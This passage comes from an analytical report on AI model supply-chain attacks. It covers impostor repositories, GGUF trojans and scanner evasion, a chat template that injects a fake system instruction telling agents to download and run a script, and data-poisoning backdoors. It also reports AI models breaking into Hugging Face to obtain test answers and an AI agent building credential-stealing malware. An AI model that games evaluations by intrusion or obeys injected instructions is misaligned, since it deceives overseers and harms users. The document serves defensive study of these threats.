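These were demonstrations, and the researchers removed the malicious code afterwards. The link between a name and its owner failed. The green mark meant only that the model would run, but a customer could easily mistake it for a judgement about the publisher.

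A signature check would have exposed the stranger if the original publisher had signed the model and the deployer required that publisher's identity. The usual account check is weaker, because an old link on the publisher's website would now lead to the stranger's repository. The creation date would be a better clue, since a repository created last week can't have supplied a model that the deployer has used for two years. A file scan might have recognised the code that connected to the researchers' server. A benchmark would not have helped, because that code ran as soon as the platform deployed the model, and a stranger with a copy of the original weights could reproduce the original scores.

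Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and stops customers from deploying them. The scan might miss a deleted name that a stranger registers within a day, since an account with that name would exist again.

### A copy of an OpenAI release

An impostor can use a similar name instead of inheriting the original. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that the security company examined on 7 May 2026. It imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI release, and copied the model card almost word for word. The copied card linked to OpenAI's real documentation.

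The main difference was an instruction to run a script. The script displayed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader, then called a function whose name suggested it verified the files' integrity. On Windows, this function instead started a chain of downloads that ended with a program for stealing saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The script fetched its commands from a public website, so the attacker could switch to different malware without changing the repository. Pinning the commit would have prevented changes to the script but not to what it downloaded.

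The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. All but 10 of the accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. The download count is therefore not a reliable measure of the number of victims, but it may have helped to attract them.

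Provenance failed at the link between the Open-OSS account and OpenAI, the company it imitated. An account check would have easily exposed this, because someone who started at OpenAI's website would have had no reason to end up at Open-OSS. A signature check would have worked only if OpenAI had signed its release and the user knew to expect that signature. Few models are signed, so a missing signature would have looked normal.

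A scanner that examined scripts could have flagged this one, which turned off a basic security check on web connections before running commands from the internet. A benchmark would have been too late, because anyone who followed the instructions on the page would already have run the script.

The attacker had probably tried this before. Some of the suspicious accounts that liked the repository also followed an account called anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. Their names referred to DeepSeek, Qwen and other well-known models, and they contained nearly the same script, which fetched its commands from the same address.

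### Repositories with no model inside

Some impostors uploaded repositories that contained no model. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The campaign began in September 2026. The attacker presented the files as small Qwen2 models for testing and aimed them at people who run models on servers with graphics cards.

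The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. It contained a script instead of a model, and the script secretly mined cryptocurrency on the user's server. Some versions also let the attacker control the server remotely.

The script worked only if the user turned on trust_remote_code, a setting that lets Python code from the repository run while the model loads. Hugging Face's automatic scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog, found nothing. They checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and didn't detect what this code would do. Pluto Security discovered the first wave only because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts involved, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

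The attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download. That fits Pluto Security's warning that the number of downloads isn't the number of infected servers.

Deployers who followed a link from Qwen's own website would have avoided these accounts. A benchmark of qwen2-tiny would have failed immediately because there was nothing to test, but the miner would already have been running. Most people wouldn't have run a benchmark anyway, because a tiny test model is meant for checking whether the server works. Deployers may be least careful about who published a model when they plan to delete it five minutes later, even though that is enough time for a script to run.

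ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's research on a later, similar case. On 24 November, an account published a repository called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, whose files contained code for stealing passwords and keys from any machine that loaded them. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and uploaded the repository, though nobody has identified the person directing it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and leaked the agent's credentials.

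Five hours later, the same account, now under a new name, published mistral-7b-utterance. The earlier repository had included malicious pickle files, which scanners look for, but the new one had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Nine of them were tests, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

The account kept its internal ID when it changed its name, but a deployer who had learned to avoid the old name wouldn't have recognised the new one. A deployer who checked the account would still have seen that it was newly created and had no connection to Meta or Mistral, which make the genuine models. Checking signatures would have helped only if the deployer required one from one of those companies.

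These cases also support preventing untrusted code from running when a model is opened, which a deployer can do without knowing who published it. Leaving trust_remote_code off stops a repository's Python code from running as the model loads, and recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, block the malicious pickle files by default.

### Five malicious models in a scan of 3.27 million

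Attackers have also used GGUF files, which seem safer in this respect because programs such as llama.cpp read the weights and settings without running any Python code from the file. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these contained GGUF files. The scan found five malicious repositories from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November.

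| Account | Repositories | Downloads by 27 November | Hidden content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF | 1,488 | Windows trojan and altered template |
| Mir2k | Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF | 458 | Windows trojan and altered template |
| timdedid | Three copies of one Qwen3 1.7B model | 482 in total | Altered template |

Hugging Face had disabled all five by 28 November, when the download count was 2,807. The "2400+ Victims" in the report's title is misleading, because one person can download a model several times and never run it. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

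The timdedid models targeted AI agents. When the user's latest message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had shown in the laboratory that a template could hijack an agent's tools in a similar way. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

"What is" is an unusually common trigger. Many benchmark questions contain it, so an ordinary test would probably have activated the instruction repeatedly. But most benchmarks don't give the model a command line, and someone who looked only at the final score would have seen at most a lower number. Comparing the template with Qwen's original would have revealed the instruction.

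The takedown on Hugging Face didn't remove every copy. On 29 November, Cornelißen found one with 173 downloads on Ollama, another service that distributes models for people to run at home. He identified it without downloading it by matching the SHA-256 hash in Ollama's file list to the one Malspark had published. A hash can reliably identify a file already known to be malicious, whatever its name and wherever it is hosted.

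### Mir2k, commit by commit

The two Mir2k repositories are a good test of the advice to check changes after release, because the attacker uploaded the malware first and made it usable days later. The table combines dates from Cornelißen with details from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) and Faisal.

| Date in November 2026 | Change | What a careful visitor could have found |
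|---|---|---|
| 22 | A new account creates 14 repositories, 12 of them empty | No earlier releases, and names of models that don't exist yet |
| 22 and 24 | It uploads two models with clean templates and a trojan at the end of each file | Extra bytes after the weights |
| 26 | It replaces both templates | New file hashes, and a strange command at the start of every answer |
| 26, about nine hours later | It replaces both templates again, so that the command searches more of the user's computer | New hashes again |

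The 12 empty repositories were named after models that people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B. Mir2k presumably meant to fill them when the real models came out. The hub would then have shown creation dates earlier than the official announcements.

Mir2k hid the trojan after the model weights in GGUF files. Each file begins with a list of where every block of weights starts and ends. Software that loads the model reads those blocks and ignores anything after the last one, so Mir2k could attach a Windows program there without affecting the model. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency, but it couldn't start by itself. Until 26 November, it did nothing and both models answered normally.

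The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

Someone who benchmarked either model on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, because the template was clean and the extra bytes did not affect the answers. By the next evening, reading a single answer would have been enough to raise suspicion, but an automatic benchmark that searches the text for the right answer might have ignored the extra line.

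Antivirus programs and pickle scanners also failed to raise an alert. One file had about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, which hid it from any scanner that read only the last few kilobytes. The other contained a compressed version of the trojan with no recognisable signature. Cornelißen adds that Hugging Face's own virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, and even at 4 bits per weight, a model with 9 billion weights takes up more than twice that. Malspark's tool, gguf-radar, instead calculates where the weights should end and looks for anything beyond that point.

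The commit history would have been more useful. Each edit to the template gave the whole GGUF file a new hash, so a visitor would have seen that a file of several gigabytes had changed two to four days after release. But they would have had to extract the template from both versions to discover that only the template had changed. A deployer who had pinned the earlier commit would have avoided the command but still had the trojan on disk.

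A signature would have made no difference, because Mir2k could have signed every version under its own name. People accepted a modified copy from an unfamiliar account that didn't pretend to be Qwen. Both models were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had altered them to refuse fewer requests. The original laboratory is unlikely to publish such a version, so people who want one often have to rely on an unknown publisher. The best available evidence about Mir2k was the account's age and its lack of earlier releases.

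Rebuilding the file might also have missed the attack, because comparing only the weights, as Liu and Tsai did, could have shown a perfect match. Only a comparison of the complete file would have revealed the trojan. The usual loader for Safetensors files prevents this by rejecting any file whose weights don't fill it exactly. GGUF programs could block this hiding place the same way, no matter who published the model.

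### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In these cases the hub's records were accurate, so a deployer who read them carefully had a good chance of spotting the attacker. But an intruder inside the hub could alter those records.

Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services use. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications it hosts for users), and verified that its own published software was clean. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

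Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The company had been testing the models' hacking abilities, and the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. The incident also shows how a test score can mislead, since a model that has obtained the answers can score well without solving the problems.

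Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) distinguishes what the models could reach from what they changed. It lists an internal database, production systems and a small set of source-code repositories among the things the models reached. They also obtained write permission. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys, but the models still read one secret record containing 136 keys.

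Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that reached users, and no writes to the database from the machines it examined. Elastic, a security company, notes that the later timeline again reports no tampering with other models on the hub, and that the accessed customer content was in five datasets.

The finding of no tampering is more credible because outside specialists helped with the investigation and Hugging Face published embarrassing details. But it depends on the logs and machines that the investigators examined, and few deployers could repeat their work. A deployer who had saved a model's file hashes before 9 July could check that model independently. Somebody would probably notice if a famous model had been replaced, because many people have old copies, but an obscure model might have no copy outside the hub.

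The intrusion also weakens the case for treating the hub's records as separate pieces of evidence. One company runs the systems that supply the account name, creation date, badge, commit list and reported hashes, so a deployer who checks all five is still relying on one source. An intruder with enough access could falsify them all so that they still matched each other. Nothing suggests that this happened in July.

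An intruder might be able to forge a signature that relies on the hub's own login. A signature tied to an identity outside the hub, as IBM's is for Granite, avoids this problem.

### Which link failed in each case

For each attack, the table shows the weak link and whether each check would have exposed it to a deployer who ran that check before loading the model.

| Case | Link that failed | Signature check | Account check | File scan | Benchmark |
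|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused names, Unit 42 | A name and its original owner | Yes, if the original publisher signed | Perhaps, from the creation date | Perhaps | No, the code ran on deployment |
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter, HiddenLayer | An account and the company it imitated | Yes, if OpenAI signed and users expected it | Yes | Yes, if it examined scripts | Too late |
| False Qwen2 models, Antipov | An account and the model's real maker | Yes, if users required the maker's signature | Yes | No, the hub's scanners found nothing | Too late |
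| Credential stealers, ThreatRoundup | An account and the model's real maker | Yes, if users required the maker's signature | Yes | Perhaps for the first, no warning on the second | Too late |
| Mir2k, Düzgün | A modified copy and any known publisher | No | Yes, as a new account | Only if it looked for extra bytes | No before 26 November, perhaps after |
| timdedid, Düzgün | A modified copy and any known publisher | No | Publisher unknown | Only if it examined the template | Perhaps, from odd answers |
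| Intrusion at Hugging Face | The hub and its own records | Yes for any altered model signed from outside | No, if the intruder changed the records | Depends on the change | Depends on the change |

The entries for the intrusion are hypothetical because investigators found no altered model. The account check performs well in the other cases partly because the attackers made little effort to look established.

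Benchmarks are a poor defense against both the laboratory attacks and the reported ones, but for different reasons. SilentCall's poisoned agents scored well. Several of the reported repositories couldn't have produced a score at all, and they were dangerous because a deployer has to load a model before testing it. The reported attacks are strong evidence for checking the publisher first, but much weaker evidence that attackers use high scores to win deployers' trust.

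### What the reports could miss

All these reports concern files, templates and names, which are the parts of a model that people can read. An analyst can see which address a suspicious script contacts, or publish a trojan's hash so others can search for it. People can't read a backdoor in the weights this way, so somebody would have to use the trigger, notice the bad answer and suspect that it was deliberate. If a coding assistant wrote one insecure line a month, a developer would most likely correct it and assume it was an ordinary mistake.

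The lack of reported weight backdoors is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. A better reason to expect few of them from ordinary criminals is that these criminals want passwords and cryptocurrency, and can get both with a short script. Training a backdoor takes more work, and the attacker then has to wait for someone to deploy the model somewhere useful. A backdoor would suit a patient attacker with a particular target, and such attacks are the least likely to be reported publicly.

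Malspark's result needs the same caution. Its count of five in 3,273,389 repositories is about one in 650,000, or one in 45,000 among those with GGUF files. But the scan counted only repositories that were public on 26 November and had a suspicious template or hidden bytes in a GGUF file. Pluto Security had found 31 malicious repositories a month earlier by looking for something else. The scan also couldn't detect harmful behaviour that a model had learned in training, and without an independent list of malicious templates, nobody can measure how many it missed.

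People don't choose repositories at random either. Someone who searches for the newest uncensored version of a popular model faces a higher risk than someone who follows a link from the laboratory's website, and an average over millions of repositories doesn't show this difference.

Most of the reports come from companies that sell security products, which have a reason to publicise the kind of attack their tools can find. Malspark, for example, used its report to introduce a free scanner. The basic facts seem sound, since Hugging Face removed the repositories after investigating them, but the reported cases are skewed towards crude malware uploaded by strangers. None of these attackers first spent years earning trust as a genuine contributor, as the person behind the backdoor in the compression software xz Utils did.

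## What a genuine signature leaves unproved

The most serious objection to relying on origin is that a genuine publisher can release a harmful model. The account can be the right one, the signature can match the expected identity, and the hash can match a colleague's old copy, yet the weights can still contain a backdoor. An honest publisher might have trained the model on data that somebody else poisoned. An insider or a thief might have used the publisher's signing process. Or the publisher might have spent years earning trust in order to abuse it.

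### Poisoned training data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the model and its training data are. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the web text a laboratory trains on, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

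About 250 of these documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred documents were not enough.

The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly harmless output, because they could measure it without first turning the model into an assistant. They also tried a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

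A newer experiment tested an attack closer to theft. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The hidden command downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the script at any time.

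Most of the damage came from documents that stated a rule in ordinary prose. One, a note about a routine software fix, mentioned that a certain file path now triggers the command. The table shows how often the finished agents issued the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

| Parameters | Trigger: a file path containing "anthropic" | Trigger: a rare string of punctuation |
|---|---|---|
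| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. Before agent training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

This attack needed far more than 250 documents, though, since a 0.1% share is about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the largest agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run with the weaker trigger.

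The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random web page would end up there. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many laboratories use, and inserted comments into the saved copies. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the usual quality filters:

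0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, placing 250 documents would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible for an automated program. Placing 500,000 documents would take attempts on nearly 400 million pages. Even the 190,000 estimate is probably too low, because the comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens.

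The two 2026 papers report opposite trends as models grow. Graf and colleagues used planted comments to make models favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million parameters kept under 15%. In the agent experiment, larger models were more vulnerable. The two experiments tested different behaviours, poison wording and model sizes, so it isn't clear which trend would hold for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

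Laboratories can filter their data, but filters may miss poisoned data that looks like normal text. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), an attack that poisoned fine-tuning data had an average success rate of 56% with no defence. The best of five defences, paraphrasing the data, reduced that rate to 36%.

### A bad release from the genuine account

In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a set of popular JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure software builds, the attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code on GitHub, and a badly configured workflow ran their code before anyone had approved it. The code left malicious files in a shared cache. When TanStack's real release workflow later used that cache, the attackers' code stole the workflow's login token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

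The packages had valid Sigstore signatures and signed records that named the right repository and workflow. A deployer who compared the signer with the expected identity would have accepted all 84. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI company Mistral.

CoSAI argues that signing makes such attacks harder to hide because the attacker must compromise both the system that produces the files and the system that issues certificates. The TanStack attackers needed to compromise only the first, since a stolen token was enough to get a genuine certificate from the certificate authority. They attacked software packages, but a laboratory that signs its models through an automated workflow could be vulnerable in the same way.

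An insider wouldn't need to steal a token. If they had helped train the model, an extra signature at the end of training wouldn't expose them.

### A reputation built for the attack

The attack on xz Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux, took more than two years. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and then more. In 2022, several people who appear nowhere else online complained that the project's only maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and should hand over control. Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and that he had been struggling with his mental health. By the end of that year, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 he published his first release.

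Version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils, released on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on some Linux servers without logging in. Lasse Collin, the project's maintainer, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the infected archives. The signature was therefore genuine, and Jia Tan had a two-year record of useful work.

Most of the malicious code in xz was in the project's public repository, disguised as test files for the compression program. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that the script that activated it was only in the archives people downloaded. Someone who compared an archive with the repository could have found the script, but legitimate xz releases also contained files that weren't in the repository, so an extra file wasn't suspicious in itself.

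Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the backdoor in xz Utils about a month after the release because remote logins on his test machine had slowed from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. A backdoor in a model's weights would be harder to find by accident. It changes the values of the weights but not the number of calculations, so the model runs at the same speed. There is also no readable source code from which to rebuild the weights for comparison. An attacker could publish good fine-tuned models for two years and then release a backdoored one, and the account would pass every check on its history.

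### What a known identity is still worth

Knowing who the publisher is still helps. An established company could lose customers and staff if it were caught planting a backdoor, and a court can order it to pay damages or hand over its records. Jia Tan had a track record, but nobody has publicly established who he was. A long history is therefore better grounds for trust when it belongs to an identifiable organisation or person.

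CoSAI treats a signature as a claim by a named party. A deployer who learns that the claim was false can stop trusting that party. Losing that trust is a real penalty for a company that has spent ten years building its reputation, but it means little to someone who can open another account in five minutes, or to anyone whose false claims are never discovered.

CoSAI goes too far when it writes that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature would help a publisher prove that somebody altered the model after its release, but it would be evidence against the publisher if the harm was already in the signed file.

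Knowing who signed a release also helps people find and withdraw bad files. After the xz attack, Collin could tell users that anything he had signed was safe, which left only Jia Tan's releases under suspicion. Debian reverted to an older version on the day Freund privately reported the problem.

In December 2024, attackers published four infected versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that signed records showed the first versions had come through the project's real workflow, so investigators knew to look at the source code and the build. The later versions had no such records, which showed that the attackers had switched to a stolen token.

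Models are harder to recall than packages. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which ran on the company's own servers, after outsiders found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A laboratory can publish the hash of a bad release, and deployers who kept records can check whether they have it. But the hash doesn't help people with fine-tuned or quantized copies unless they know which model theirs came from.

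### Working out the odds

Some simple arithmetic shows how identity and test results combine. The starting chances below are assumptions for illustration. Nobody has measured the real ones, and Semgrep's observation that no widely used open model is publicly known to have been poisoned doesn't supply a number. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 models from established publishers contains a backdoor, and 1 in 100 from unknown uploaders. A test changes the odds like this:

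odds after passing = odds before × (share of backdoored models that pass ÷ share of clean models that pass)

If backdoored and clean models do equally well on a benchmark, the fraction is 1 and a good score changes nothing.

Microsoft's scanner does better. It missed 5 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms, so a pass cuts the odds that a model is backdoored about eightfold. With only 41 backdoored models tested, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 19. The false-alarm rate hardly matters. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged a tenth of clean models, a pass would still cut the odds about sevenfold.

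The eightfold reduction applies only to fixed-reply backdoors like those in that test. Haselhorst and colleagues searched 512 outputs from their Harry Potter model for the leaks that the scanner relies on, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. The last column of the table therefore assumes that one backdoor in five is of the kind the scanner can find, and that the scanner always misses the rest.

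| Publisher | Assumed chance of a backdoor | After a good benchmark score | After a clean scan, if the scanner suits the backdoor | After a clean scan, if it suits one backdoor in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established, no known motive | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Unknown | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 810 | 1 in 120 |
| Established, with a motive | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 60 |

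With these numbers, an unknown uploader's model that has passed the scan is still about 12 times as likely to be backdoored as an unscanned model from an established publisher. Closing the gap would take three such scans, each catching backdoors that the others missed, but scanners that look for the same signs would probably miss the same backdoors.

The bottom row shows how the conclusion can reverse. A defence ministry considering a model from a famous company might put the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 50 if the company's government is hostile and could order it to plant one. A model from a hobbyist who has never heard of the ministry would then be safer even before any test, unless it is a fine-tuned copy of the company's model. Checking the signature would only confirm that the model came from that company. A capable government would also probably avoid any backdoor that a public scanner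 can find, so a clean scan should reassure the ministry less than the table suggests.

A scan result can also outweigh a publisher's good reputation. Suppose the scanner flags 1% of clean models. If it flags a model from the established publisher in the top row, the chance that the model has a backdoor rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 115, close to the chance for an unscanned model from an unknown uploader. The deployer should investigate a flagged model before using it, whoever signed it.

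Poisoned web data narrows the gap in risk between publishers. If every model had a further 1 in 1,000 chance of having picked up a backdoor from the web, the total risk would be about 1 in 910 for the established publisher and 1 in 91 for the unknown one. The unknown publisher would then be 10 times as risky instead of 100, and checking who published a model could not bring the risk below 1 in 1,000.

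These figures depend on the starting assumptions. For example, a deployer who thinks unknown uploaders are only five times as risky as established ones should prefer a scanned model from an unknown uploader to an unscanned model from an established one, provided the scanner is suited to the type of backdoor the model is likely to have.

### Proving the process as well as the publisher

If a genuine publisher can release a bad model, the deployer wants evidence of how the publisher made it. This evidence can range from a signed record of one automated step to a mathematical proof of the whole training run.

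A build record is a signed statement of which automated system produced a file, from which source and with which settings. SLSA grades the systems that issue these records. At its second level, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record, which stops an impostor from claiming that a package came from someone else's source code. At the third level, the service must also keep builds from interfering with each other and from reaching the signing credentials. Some reports wrongly described the packages in the TanStack attack as having third-level records, but according to SLSA, a system meeting that level would have prevented the cache poisoning behind the attack.

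Requiring every release to be built automatically from the public source would also have made the xz attack harder, because Jia Tan would have had to put the missing script there, where others could read it. But a build record can't show that the source was harmless, and it suits short jobs, such as converting or uploading a model, better than training runs that last weeks.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that publishers also sign claims about how a model was trained, including the datasets, code, software versions, settings, hardware and logs. A second set of claims would cover the release, including the file format, any code inside it, scan results and the permissions the model needs. Each claim would include the model's hash, so nobody could attach it to a different file. Before a model entered a company's systems, an automatic gate would check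 the claims and then allow, quarantine or block the model.

A deployer can verify only who made each of the claims that Tan and colleagues call "verifiable", and which file it concerns. A signed statement about a dataset doesn't prove that the laboratory used that dataset, or that it used no others. The proposal is a short position paper, and Tan and colleagues have yet to measure how many attacks the gate would stop, how much it would slow a company down or how many harmless models it would quarantine.

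The publisher would record its claims about a release in a bill of materials, a standard list of what went into a product. An AI bill of materials can include datasets, earlier models and software. It would be most useful after someone discovers a problem with a dataset, because a deployer could search the lists for every model that used it. But it wouldn't show that a reputable dataset contained 250 bad documents.

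A proof of training, the cryptographic method that Goldwasser and colleagues suggested, would go further by showing that the weights came from the agreed data, procedure and random numbers. It would catch an insider who swapped the weights after training or secretly added data. It wouldn't catch poison in the agreed data, so a proof for the backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues trained would have been valid.

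| Evidence | What it establishes | Main cost | Use on large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the files | Who released these exact files | Minutes of computing at most | Routine at NVIDIA, including a 70-billion-parameter model |
| Build record | Which system made the file, and from what | A secure, isolated build service | Common for busy software projects, better suited to conversion than to training |
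| Signed training and release claims | Who made each claim, and about which file | Keeping complete records, not yet measured | Proposed by Tan and colleagues, with no results |
| Bill of materials | What the publisher lists as ingredients | Tracing and recording every ingredient | Patchy, since few models on Hugging Face declare even their training data |
| Proof of training | That the agreed data and procedure produced the weights | More computing than the training itself | Out of reach for users of even the fully open models that Zingg and colleagues examined |

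Current practice is mostly in the first row. CoSAI describes three stages of adoption: signing the files, linking the signatures of related models, and adding signed details of how each model was made. In September 2025, the software it recommended handled signatures, but support for signed provenance records was still planned.

Independent auditors could fill part of the gap without waiting for proofs of training. Semgrep wants laboratories to let outsiders examine their data, filtering and training. An auditor could then sign a summary of what it checked, much as SLSA suggests for software, so deployers wouldn't each have to repeat the work. Deployers would be trusting a second identity, but an attacker would have to deceive or corrupt both the laboratory and the auditor. The auditor could still miss a few hundred poisoned documents among billions, and would need enough access to detect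 any training data the laboratory hadn't shown it.
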